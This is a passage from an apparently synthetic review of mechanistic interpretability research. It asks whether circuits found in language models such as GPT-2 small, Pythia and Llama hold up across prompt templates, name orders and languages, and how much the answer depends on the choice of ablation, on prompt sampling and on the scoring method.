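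Nainani and colleagues also noticed that name order matters. On DoubleIO prompts, both GPT-2 small and the rebuilt circuit do better when the indirect object comes first ("When Mary and John...") than when the subject does. They suggest that previous-token head 2.2 plays a part, because it attends mostly to whichever name came first. But the direction of the effect is puzzling. According to the circuit explanation, previous-token heads help signal that a name has repeated, so extra attention to Mary should increase the suppression of Mary and make these prompts harder. The researchers leave a detailed study of this mechanism to later work.

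### Name order and the word "and"

Wang and colleagues averaged over both name orders, ABBA (Mary, John, John) and BABA (John, Mary, John), and described a single circuit. There were early signs that averaging hid a difference between the two orders.

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, used sparse autoencoders to compare the circuits for one sentence in the two orders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers call these entries features and work out what each one represents from the text that activates it. The two sentences gave consistent circuits at the level of heads, which agreed well with the original study, but Ge and colleagues describe the circuits as completely different at the level of features.

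In the BABA sentence, "Mary" follows "and", which activates a feature for an entity in that position. The second "John" activates a feature that raises the score of "and", the word that followed "John" the first time. By the end of the sentence, the model attends to entities that follow "and", and the name movers copy "Mary". This can't work in the ABBA sentence, where "Mary" comes before "and". Instead, "Mary" activates a feature that GPT-4 described as relating to people or objects likely to be the main topic, and the model attends to that feature at the end of the sentence. Ge and colleagues call their reading, which rests on a single pair of sentences, non-rigorous and warn that an analysis of particular inputs might not generalize.

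Kissane and colleagues tested the importance of "and" more directly by studying the position signal that the S-inhibition heads pass on, which Wang and colleagues had interpreted as the distance between the subject's two mentions. They ablated the features in attention layer 5 one at a time and found three whose ablation noticeably lowered the logit difference. All three responded to repeated words that had earlier appeared just before or just after "and". This suggested that the signal encodes which side of "and" the repeated name first appeared on.

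They also checked the idea without relying on the autoencoder. They patched the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6, at the subject's second mention, with values from altered prompts. They scored the effect on the model's logit difference, where 100% means that patching did no damage and 0% means that it did as much damage as setting those outputs to zero. The first set of altered prompts changed all the names and added filler text at the start and between the subject's two mentions, which changed both absolute position and distance but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The score was 93%. The second set only replaced "and" with "alongside", and the score was 43%.

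This rules out distance as the main content of the signal. The 43% doesn't measure how well GPT-2 small completes sentences that use "alongside", since the experiment put a signal from such a sentence into an ordinary one. The model might have some other way to handle those sentences, but the result does cast doubt on the original explanation for them. All the templates that Nainani and colleagues used join the two names with "and", so their results don't cover prompts without "and" between the names. One such prompt is "Mary met John for lunch, and afterwards John handed the bill to", where the "and" comes after both names.

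### Tracing a circuit for each prompt

A circuit averaged over many prompts can't show whether the model processes them all the same way. Franco and colleagues developed ACC++, a method that traces a separate circuit for each prompt. When an attention head attends to a particular token, ACC++ finds the components that caused it to do so, then repeats this step for those components, back to the start of the model.

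The method relies on the formula for attention. Before the model turns scores into weights, the score that a head gives to token s from position d is

score = x_d · Ω x_s

Here x_d and x_s are the vectors at the two positions, and Ω is a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits Ω into a sum of simple terms. Each term pairs a direction u_k at the attending position with a direction v_k at the other one, and has a strength σ_k. The vector x_d is itself a sum of the outputs o_i of earlier components, so the score breaks down into small contributions:

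score = Σ_i Σ_k σ_k (o_i · u_k)(v_k · x_s)

Each contribution is a candidate signal, written by one earlier component in one direction. Breaking down the vector x_s in the same way gives a second list of candidates, for the token the head attends to.

ACC++ then estimates how much each candidate raises the attention weight, using integrated gradients, the averaging technique also used in EAP-IG. It uses the final weight instead of the raw score because a component that raises every token's score equally doesn't change where the head attends. The method removes the most important candidates one by one until the weight falls below 2.5/n, where n is the number of tokens available to the head. With 15 tokens, that threshold is about 0.17. The removed candidates are the signals that caused the head to attend there.

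Tracing starts with the components that directly raise the score of the right answer and moves backward through the heads that feed them. It uses a single run of the model, without a corrupted prompt or an average over a dataset. In GPT-2 small, traces of indirect-object prompts average about 85 components and 154 edges.

ACC++ doesn't follow signals back through MLPs, so the trace doesn't show what caused an important signal that an MLP wrote. The threshold is also a rule of thumb. Franco and colleagues did check that the signals affect the model's output as well as its attention. Ablating subsets of the signals often changed performance on the indirect-object task, while ablating random signals had much weaker effects.

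### Order, wording and language

Franco and colleagues built 3,000 indirect-object prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. They traced each prompt that the model answered correctly, scored the overlap between every pair of traces, and grouped similar traces. An edge counted as shared only if it connected the same components and used the same direction in both traces.

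GPT-2 small's traces fell into two groups by name order, one for ABBA prompts and one for BABA prompts, with no clear division by wording. The traces of Pythia-160M, an open research model of similar size, formed many small groups that followed the wording, with little sign of a consistent split by name order. The traces of Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google, leaned toward a split by name order but didn't divide cleanly by either order or wording. Each model's groups were more distinct when the comparison used edges instead of components, and more distinct still when it included directions.

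In Pythia-160M, a small change in a prompt's wording can change the circuit. Some prompts describe two people "working at the store", while others describe them "commuting to the station", which adds a "to" before the one at the end of the prompt. In the trace of a "commuting" prompt, head 4.5 also marks the final "to" as a word that comes before a noun phrase, which appears to help the model identify which "to" introduces the recipient. The trace of a "working" prompt lacks this step, but the two circuits are otherwise very similar.

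For GPT-2 small, Franco and colleagues picked the most typical trace from each group and compared the signals reaching each head using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and negative for opposing ones. Many signals were nearly the same in both orders, such as those reaching induction head 5.9. The clearest exception was name mover 9.9, which attends to the indirect object in both orders but because of different signals. The signals arriving at the end of the sentence had a negative similarity, and those on the name itself had a similarity near zero.

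They then had a language model describe each signal based on text that strongly activates it. In the BABA trace, for the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a parallel pair. S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. In the ABBA trace the indirect object comes first, so this label doesn't apply, and head 9.9 relies on vaguer cues about sentence structure and repetition.

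It is easy to read too much into automatic descriptions like these. Franco and colleagues call them suggestive, and for only 63% of the GPT-2 small signals they tested could a second language model use the description to tell real examples from random ones better than chance. The BABA account is more believable because it agrees with Ge and colleagues, who found a feature for an entity after "and", and with Kissane and colleagues, whose patching experiment didn't depend on descriptions. The ABBA account has less support because it is unclear whether a "main topic" feature and generic structural cues are the same thing.

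Franco and colleagues wrote 800 indirect-object prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced them in mGPT, a multilingual model. Most of the same heads and MLPs appeared in all four languages, but the traces grouped first by name order and then by language. Gemma-2 2B also used mostly the same components across languages, but its traces grouped by language and not by name order. Some of mGPT's signals therefore seem to be common to the four languages and others specific to one.

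More closely related languages had more similar traces, with Spanish and Portuguese mixing most. Across language pairs, the average distance between circuits correlated at 0.83 with a measure of difference in syntax and at 0.88 with a measure of how distantly related the languages are. These correlations come from only six pairs of four languages, and Franco and colleagues ask readers to treat them as suggestive. Some of the difference between traces may come from the words themselves, since a signal that comes straight from the embedding of "and" may not match one from "et" even if both do the same job. The grouping therefore doesn't show that the model follows a different procedure in French.

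### Same heads, different inputs

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the indirect-object circuit generalizes surprisingly well. Franco and colleagues find that the traces form distinct families even on ordinary prompts, with no single universal circuit. The two groups mostly agree about what happens inside GPT-2 small but differ in what they count as the same circuit.

Nainani and colleagues list heads and the edges between them, pooled over both name orders. At that level of detail, the new prompts add inputs to heads already in the circuit. Franco and colleagues also record which direction each edge uses, and at that level changing the name order is enough to produce a different circuit. These results can both be true. Head 9.9, for example, is in the circuit in every case and always moves a name to the output, but the information that leads it to the right name depends on the sentence,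 a difference that a list of heads doesn't show.

This reconciliation is partly an inference. Franco and colleagues didn't trace prompts that repeat the indirect object, so there is no direct evidence of which signals GPT-2 small uses on DoubleIO prompts. Their traces also show some substitution between heads. Head 3.2 in the typical BABA trace receives nearly the same signal as head 4.7 in the ABBA trace, so "same heads" describes the main parts well but the rest less precisely.

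### What remains of the original explanation

The list of important heads has held up best. Path patching finds the same name movers, S-inhibition heads and duplicate-detecting heads when both names repeat, and feature-level analysis finds largely the same groups in both name orders. The heads also seem to keep their broad roles, with the name movers copying a name and the S-inhibition heads directing the name movers. This evidence covers only GPT-2 small on sentences close to the original templates. Wang and colleagues made no claims about other models, and the Pythia-160M results suggest that the details may not carry over.

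The original circuit reproduces the model's behavior only on prompts where one name repeats. It specifies heads at fixed positions, and when a second name also repeats, those positions leave out part of what the model uses. Kissane and colleagues' result replaces the guess that the position signal measures distance.

The three-step rule does worse. It predicts failure where GPT-2 small usually succeeds. On DoubleIO prompts, the model favors the right name by an average of 2.118. A looser rule fits better, in which each repeated name loses some of its score and, in these sentences, the subject loses more. This rule describes the drop from 3.484 to 2.118 to 1.227, but it doesn't predict the size of the drop or explain why the subject loses more.

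Even the looser rule may be incomplete on ordinary prompts. Wang and colleagues describe a process of elimination, in which the model outputs "Mary" because it has ruled out John. In the BABA trace, the model also has a signal favoring the indirect object, since several heads mark it as the second item of the pair and head 9.9 responds to that mark. Both mechanisms give the same answer on every sentence of the form "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", so accuracy on those prompts can't distinguish them.

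## Whether one task has one mechanism

Researchers usually search for a circuit by averaging over all the prompts in a task, which assumes that the model handles every prompt the same way. GPT-2 small's traces already fall into groups by name order, and Rai and colleagues looked for similar groups in other tasks and larger models.

### One circuit from two tasks

They began with a set of prompts that mixed two tasks, addition and entity binding. The addition prompts looked like "10 + 50 =". Each entity binding prompt listed objects and their containers, then asked about one container. For example, if the medicine is in box D and the rose is in box C, and the prompt ends with "Box D contains the", the correct next word is "medicine".

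Rai and colleagues used EAP-IG to search for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran one search on 600 addition prompts, one on 600 entity-binding prompts, and one on 300 of each. They kept the top-ranked 5% of edges from each search and scored the circuits on 200 held-out prompts per task.

| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
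| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task, so the model seems to use a different mechanism for each. But the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit built for that task alone. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores would have no reason to suspect that it contains two mechanisms.

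This can happen because edge scores are averaged across prompts. An edge that scores 1.0 on every addition prompt and 0 on every entity-binding prompt averages 0.5 over an even mix, which still ranks it far above an edge that scores 0.1 on everything. The same is true of edges that matter only for entity binding. But an edge that scores 1.0 on one prompt in fifty and 0 on the rest averages only 0.02, so a mechanism used that rarely can be missed.

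The mixed circuit's edges fit this account. About 28% of them are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% are in neither. The search therefore mostly combined the two existing circuits and did not find a new mechanism that serves both tasks.

Rai and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and task pair with EAP-IG. Every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks, while single-task circuits scored below 0.30 on the other task in 13 of 20 cases. The result depends partly on the search method. With plain edge attribution patching, a cruder method that doesn't average gradients over blended prompts, the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so the search had in effect found a circuit for one task. The pattern seen with EAP-IG appeared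 in seven of the nine pairs tested with the cruder method. A search can therefore merge two mechanisms without lowering the faithfulness score, but it doesn't always do so.

### Thirty-two versions of four tasks

A single task may contain several mechanisms. This is more worrying than the mixing of separate tasks, because few researchers would mix addition with entity binding by accident. To look for multiple mechanisms within a task, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 versions of four tasks: 7 of indirect-object identification, 17 of entity binding, 5 of addition and 3 of sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list of names. Some versions change how much the prompt contains, such as three people instead of two. Others change the position of the queried box or the wording of the prompt, and others change the kind of item, replacing "Mary" and "John" with "Person X" and "Person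 Y".

The team found a separate circuit for each version and then ran it on other versions of the same task. They compared only versions that differ in one respect, so that a failure could be traced to that change. The measure is a shortfall, which compares the transferred circuit with the circuit found on the new prompts themselves:

shortfall = (faithfulness of the new prompts' own circuit) − (faithfulness of the transferred circuit)

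Both scores come from the same 200 test prompts. Faithfulness varies with which prompts are in the test set, so a small shortfall may be due to chance. To estimate this variation, the team drew two random samples from a version's test prompts, allowing repeats, scored the version's own circuit on both, and recorded the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the differences as the version's noise floor. The floors ranged from 0.013 to 0.219, with a median of 0.056. A transfer fails if its shortfall exceeds the larger of the two versions' floors.

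The team excluded one pair whose floor was about 1.22, too high for any shortfall to exceed. The other 136 pairs divide as follows:

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect-object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. The rate of two-way transfer is also low among the other 35 pairs, of which 15 transfer both ways, 16 one way and 4 neither way. The set of models also differs between tasks, because the team tested a task only in models that could do it reasonably well, so it tested addition only in Llama.

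When transfer works in only one direction, it is often from a harder version of a task to an easier one. In Llama, the circuit found on three-person sentences scored 0.98 on both three-person and two-person sentences. The circuit found on two-person sentences scored 0.90 on those but only 0.57 on three-person sentences. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-2 small showed the same asymmetry with smaller gaps. Perhaps the harder sentences require everything the easier ones do and more. This would explain why a circuit found on the simplest template, where researchers usually start, would transfer poorly.

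In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit varied considerably with the position of the queried item. Each prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes, and only the box asked about in the last sentence changes. On prompts about the eighth box, the eighth-box circuit scored 0.93 and the first-box circuit scored 0.27. The paper's main text gives the first-box circuit's score on its own prompts as 0.93, but the full results give 0.80. Edge overlap was 0.60 to 0.76 between circuits for neighboring positions, but 0.41 between those for the first and eighth. The mechanism seems to change gradually along the list.

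Rai and colleagues also point to a 2025 study by Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, which found three interacting mechanisms for entity binding where earlier work had identified a single circuit. If the balance between such mechanisms shifts with position, circuits would diverge in roughly this way. The transfer test can't confirm that explanation, because it doesn't show what any of the edges do.

### How much the transfer test can show

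A failed transfer doesn't always mean that the model uses a different mechanism. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for lists of three objects scored only 0.41 on its own prompts and between 0.40 and 0.82 on lists of other lengths. It is a poor circuit everywhere, and moving it to new prompts lowers its score by at most 0.01. On lists of other lengths, it still scores well below the circuits found for those lengths, and all of those circuits beat it on three-object lists. These comparisons account for six of the 86 one-way transfers.

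A circuit can also pass the transfer test while matching the model poorly. The test counts only shortfalls, but a score above 1 means the circuit overstates the model's preference. Qwen's circuit for eight-object lists scored 1.98 on two-object lists, about twice what the full model achieves. This counts as a success because it is higher than the two-object circuit's own score of 1.11. On Nainani and colleagues' TripleIO prompts, a circuit outperformed the model only because the ablation had removed part of what the model uses.

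The seven pairs that fail in both directions should be the best evidence for separate mechanisms, though they vary in strength. The name and letter circuits fail on each other's prompts in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the name circuit scored 0.56 on letter prompts, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit, and the letter circuit scored 0.60 on name prompts, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit. In Llama, the circuits for the first and eighth positions also score clearly worse on each other's prompts than the circuits found for those prompts.

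The evidence is weaker for Qwen's third and eighth positions. The eighth-position circuit counts as failing on third-position prompts because it scored 0.96 and the circuit found on those prompts scored 1.08. But 0.96 is closer to 1, so the eighth-position circuit matched the model better. The third-position circuit did fail badly on eighth-position prompts, scoring 0.39 against 0.93 for the circuit found on them, so transfer between these positions seems to work in only one direction.

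Edge overlap does little to distinguish these cases. When the team split one version's prompts in half and found a circuit on each half, the two circuits had an overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.026 for random sets of edges. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. The first two medians are close to the 0.58 for circuits found on the same kind of prompt. In Llama, the circuits for adding two numbers and adding three had an overlap of only 0.36, yet each did exactly as well on the other's prompts as the circuit found on those prompts.

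The borders between human-defined tasks are no more reliable. In Qwen2.5-7B, the indirect-object circuit scored 0.47 on sequence completion, higher than the 0.27 that the first-box circuit scored on eighth-box prompts. The comparison is rough because the two scores have different baselines. Even unrelated tasks use some of the same connections, since between 24% and 41% of the edges in the mixed circuits found with EAP-IG also belonged to both single-task circuits. Shared components and failed transfer are therefore both weak evidence about whether two prompts belong to the same task.

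### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts on which the model appears to do similar computation, then searching for a circuit in each group with any existing method, instead of averaging over the whole dataset. They call this data-driven circuit discovery.

Their implementation scores every edge on each prompt separately, then marks the smallest set of edges that together account for 99% of the total score. This turns each prompt into a long list of ones and zeros, which a standard compression technique reduces to 20 numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups prompts whose numbers are close together, without receiving the task or version labels.

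When prompts from different tasks were mixed, the method formed groups that each contained only one task's prompts, in all three models. With GPT-2 small, it sorted indirect-object and sequence-completion prompts into seven groups, and the circuits from one task's groups scored near zero on almost all of the other task's prompts. Circuits from random groups of the same sizes worked about equally well on all the prompts, as a merged circuit would.

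The method was less successful within a task. For the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction, it mostly separated the versions. All the indirect-object prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into groups dominated by one version, compared with 50% by chance. Four of these pairs gave circuits that clearly covered different versions, and a fifth showed this pattern more weakly. Random grouping produced a clear boundary for two of the seven. For pairs that transferred one way or both ways, the method wasn't consistently better than random grouping.

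The team also had to specify the number of groups. When the algorithm set the number itself, it split tasks with two or three versions into a median of ten groups. A researcher with a new dataset wouldn't know how many mechanisms to expect, and the method can't yet assign a new prompt to an existing group. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses about the model's mechanisms that still need testing. Errors in the edge scores can also distort the groups, because the method compares prompts only by those scores.

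### Agreement between subjects and verbs

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, draw a more pessimistic conclusion from subject-verb agreement. In this task, a model has to choose a singular verb after "The book on the table" and a plural one after "The books on the table". Wu and colleagues used a refinement of EAP-IG to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts from several templates. They chose a circuit size at which faithfulness was, on average, within 0.2 of a perfect score.

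The prompt templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. Wu and colleagues also found template-dependent circuits in Pythia-160M and on two other tasks, indirect-object identification and number comparison.

They argue that people can express a task in an unlimited number of templates, so nobody can check them all, and a circuit that covers the whole task "may be an unattainable goal". Researchers who adjust a circuit to steer a model couldn't then rely on the adjustment when a user phrases a request in a new way. In one example, Wu and colleagues patched in a circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs on another prompt, but the model leaned toward singular verbs instead.

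The conclusion goes further than the data. Unlimited templates don't imply unlimited circuits. The agreement prompts formed two groups, and if most new templates fell into one of them, two circuits might cover the task. The case for separate mechanisms also rests mainly on how much the circuits overlap, but Chen and colleagues found two circuits for the same prompts that shared few edges. Their search was designed to avoid shared edges, though, and Wu and colleagues' search was not. Running each group's circuit on the other group's prompts would be a more direct test.

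Wu and colleagues also asked whether training could push a model toward a single circuit. Models trained to have few nonzero weights are known to have smaller circuits, which might mean they have merged their mechanisms. In such models built for code, circuits for different templates of the same task overlapped more as the number of nonzero weights fell. But overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by a similar amount, so the models may simply be reusing the same few parts for unrelated tasks.

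One suggestion from Wu and colleagues is to define a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. One task would then have one mechanism by definition. The difficulty would be deciding which prompts belong to the task, and they say there is no principled way to do that yet.

### An agreement circuit that transfers

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, reached nearly the opposite result on the same grammatical task. In Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers, they found a circuit of only 18 neurons and one attention head. They used a single template, in which a phrase such as "near the doctors" separates the subject from the verb.

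Ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns and hardly at all to singular ones. Head 13.7 then carries the information about number to the end of the prompt, where the other eight neurons raise or lower the scores of singular and plural verbs. Five of those eight push against the correct verb.

Replacing the circuit's activations with averages tested whether the circuit was necessary. The model's preference for the correct verb, measured as a difference in log probability, fell 78%, from 3.48 to 0.76. Replacing the circuit's activations with those from the same sentence with a subject of the opposite number tested whether the circuit was sufficient. The preference fell to −2.29, so the model now favored the wrong verb. Changing the subject itself would have taken it to −3.48, so the swap produced 83% of the full change.

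They then repeated the tests on other kinds of sentence, without searching for a new circuit:

| Sentence type | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original template | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing in between | The guard | 67% | 78% |
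| Sentences from Wikipedia | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

Sufficiency stayed between 81% and 88% when the researchers added an adjective or an introductory phrase, lengthened the phrase between subject and verb, or used nouns and verbs that were not used in the search. The signal also transferred between templates. Activations from sentences with a subject relative clause produced 97% of the full change when inserted into sentences of the original type.

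There were two clear exceptions. When Yao and colleagues added an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", sufficiency fell to 42%, and the model still preferred the original verb. They suggest that the neurons at the end of the prompt may work only when the verb follows a noun phrase, but they didn't test this. Activations from the shortest sentences ("The guard") also transferred poorly to the longer types, producing 53% to 59% of the full effect.

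The Wikipedia result is good evidence that the circuit works with real vocabulary and with long gaps between subject and verb. It is weaker evidence that the circuit works across sentence structures. All 80 sentences begin with "The" followed directly by the subject, as the original template does, and none has an adverb before the verb, so they avoid the one change to the template known to break the circuit. The researchers also wrote the opposite-number versions by hand and changed past-tense verbs to the present.

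Yao and colleagues don't claim to have found the whole mechanism. Another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number, and the selection of the 18 neurons was partly manual and involved several judgment calls. The circuit also doesn't describe how Pythia-1B handled agreement throughout training. Early on, two heads in the last layer did most of what head 13.7 does in the finished model. Accuracy was 99.0% at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end, so the model's behavior gave little sign that the mechanism had changed.

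### What separates the circuits that transfer

Part of the difference comes from the tests. Rai and colleagues ablate everything outside the circuit, so a circuit fails if the new prompts need even one important component that the old ones didn't. Yao and colleagues change only the circuit and leave the rest of the model running, so the model can still do whatever else a relative clause requires. Their circuit therefore only has to explain how information about number gets from the subject to the verb. For example, the first MLP lies outside their circuit, although averaging its output at the subject seriously damages the model's predictions.

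Both agreement studies could be right if many templates share a narrow channel but differ in the surrounding edges. However, the studies used different models, and neither included the other's test. Swapping the number signal between Wu and colleagues' two template groups in GPT-2 small would show whether the groups share such a channel.

The kind of change also seems to matter. Circuits usually still worked after changes that kept the relevant information and the type of answer the same, such as rewording an addition question, lengthening a repeated pattern or adding "Apparently" to the start of a sentence. They tended to fail when the new prompts varied something that the discovery prompts had held fixed. For example, if every discovery prompt is about the first box, the search can't show how a model finds the eighth. If a noun always comes just before the verb, the search can't find components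 needed only after an adverb.

This pattern comes from hindsight, and it doesn't fit every result. Rai and colleagues' passive sentences end in "by" instead of "to", so the model predicts the name from a different word. But in Llama, every circuit found on active or passive sentences scored at least 0.85 on the other kind. Someone who knew only that the last word had changed could easily have predicted a failure, as with the adverb.

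## When the measurement, not the model, produces the result

When a circuit does badly on new prompts, the model may be processing them differently, or the researcher's method may have produced the failure. Measurement problems can also hide a real change in processing. In S2 hacking, for example, the ablation made an old circuit look better at the task than the model itself. Similar problems affect almost every comparison between templates.

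### Drawing the prompts again

A circuit search uses a sample of prompts to estimate how much each edge matters across all the prompts a template could generate. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the resulting circuit as a statistical estimate that changes with the sample. The last step of the search magnifies the change because it keeps or drops each edge based on a cutoff, so a tiny change in score can remove an edge that was just above it.

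Researchers patched every edge in GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time, to measure how much each edge's effect varies across prompts. They used indirect-object prompts and a task called greater-than, in which the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its average. With edge attribution patching, a faster approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average, so the approximation added noise to variation that was already in the model.

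They then drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, allowing repeats (a bootstrap), and ran EAP-IG on each. They compared this resampling with two other changes to the data and averaged the results over three small models and three tasks. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

| What changed | Average edge overlap | Average circuit error |
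|---|---|---|
| Redrawn prompts (bootstrap) | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New dataset from the same broader family | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than rewording them did, so the wording may have had no effect even if two templates give circuits with an overlap of 0.56.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, though. The paraphrase test left out subject-verb agreement, a task with very high circuit error in at least one of the models. A bootstrap sample also contains only about 63% of the distinct original prompts, so it effectively shrinks the dataset as well as resampling it.

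Some of the circuits were also tiny. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues tried seven settings of the search method and got circuits of 3 to 33 edges. On the indirect-object task, one setting's circuit had an overlap of 0.071 with the most typical one, or one shared edge out of 14. But each of the seven circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about larger circuits that do reproduce the model's behavior.

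One proposed remedy is to repeat the search on at least 100 bootstrap samples and call a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8, a threshold described as tentative. For a claim about templates, it is more useful to compare the overlap between circuits from different templates with the overlap between circuits from different samples of prompts from the same template.

A better scoring method can remove some of the noise. Wu and colleagues call theirs CEAP, for conductance-based edge attribution patching. Both CEAP and EAP-IG move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K small steps. Write a_k for an activation on the edge at step k, and g_k for the gradient there. The scores are

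EAP-IG = (a_K − a_0) × (g_0 + g_1 + … + g_{K−1}) / K

CEAP = g_0(a_1 − a_0) + g_1(a_2 − a_1) + … + g_{K−1}(a_K − a_{K−1})

EAP-IG gives every step's gradient the same weight, while CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation moved during that step. Suppose the activation goes from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 2, and stays at 1 in the second, where the gradient is 0. The real effect on the output is 2, and CEAP gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2. EAP-IG gives 1 × (2 + 0)/2 = 1, so it would rank this edge below one with a steady effect of 1.5. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP avoids such reversals whenever the output is a sum of separate contributions, and that EAP-IG does not.

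They tested this on four models, the largest being Pythia-2.8B, and three tasks. For each task they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the four resulting circuits. The circuits found with CEAP overlapped more than those found with EAP-IG, or about as much, and were similarly faithful. CEAP is only a partial remedy because it improves the estimate of the patching scores, but exact scores also vary from prompt to prompt, so a small sample can still be misleading.

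### What replaces the rest of the model

Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% for the indirect-object circuit depends on a particular way of running the circuit alone. They replaced the outputs of heads outside it with averages, and treated each token position separately. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and changed the procedure:

- Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially, to a median well over 100%. This version is arguably the fairest test, because the explanation specifies which heads connect to which.
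- Replacing head outputs with activations from another prompt, instead of an average, lowered the score.
- Ignoring token positions lowered it too.
- Averaging over a larger set of reference prompts raised it.

A circuit's faithfulness score even depends on whether one averages over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2, both average 2.5, so averaging first gives a faithfulness of 1. Dividing first gives 0.75 and 2, which average 1.375. On the real data, dividing first gave much higher scores than the method Wang and colleagues used.

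Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no correct choice of ablation, because the ablation helps determine which task the circuit has to do. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens. Swapping in an activation from another prompt changes nothing, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the edge looks unnecessary. But setting the activation to zero removes the position information, so the edge looks essential. An earlier study tested three search methods that swap activations, but counted this edge as part of the correct circuit, so all three seemed to fall short. When Miller and colleagues matched the correct circuit to the ablation, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

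The same mechanism can make a circuit look dependent on its template. Ablation preserves whatever the reference prompts have in common, so the search can leave out the parts of the model that produce it. If a new template changes that shared content and the circuit fails, the explanation is incomplete, but the model may be working exactly as it did before.

Later work found that the choice of ablation also affects which circuit a search returns. Chen and colleagues ran the ACDC algorithm on the indirect-object task repeatedly, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. This order should not matter, because the numbering of heads within a layer has no meaning. With swapped activations, the circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in any run appeared in every run. With zero ablation, at the same threshold, the circuits averaged 2,195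 edges, and only 302 of 6,951 appeared in every run.

Researchers testing whether a circuit transfers to new prompts can guard against measurement artifacts by using the same ablation method on the old and new prompts, then repeating the comparison with a different method. If the circuit fails to transfer under only one method, the failure probably comes from the ablation procedure.

### The prompts behind an average

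A circuit can match the model on average because overshoots on some prompts cancel undershoots on others. When Miller and colleagues scored the indirect-object circuit one prompt at a time, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent.

To find the worst cases, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, tested three published circuits on a million combinations of a clean and a corrupted prompt. They measured the KL divergence between the circuit's and the model's next-token probabilities, which is 0 when the two match and grows as they differ.

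| Circuit | Average KL | 99th percentile | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring (naming the next parameter in a description of a Python function) | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The worst indirect-object prompts often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. These prompts come from the original task, so the problem appears even without a change of template. The dataset has only eight objects, and other objects might give worse results.

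The greater-than circuit held up better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's. Those cases paired a late year ending, such as 94, with a corrupted prompt that had a very early one, which makes the two sets of acceptable answers as different as possible.

The indirect-object average of 5.15 is already large, partly because the test scores every token in the vocabulary, although the explanation covers only the choice between two names. Another reason is that the test pairs each clean prompt with corrupted prompts that mention other places and objects, while the original dataset changed only the names. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the circuit chose the wrong name.

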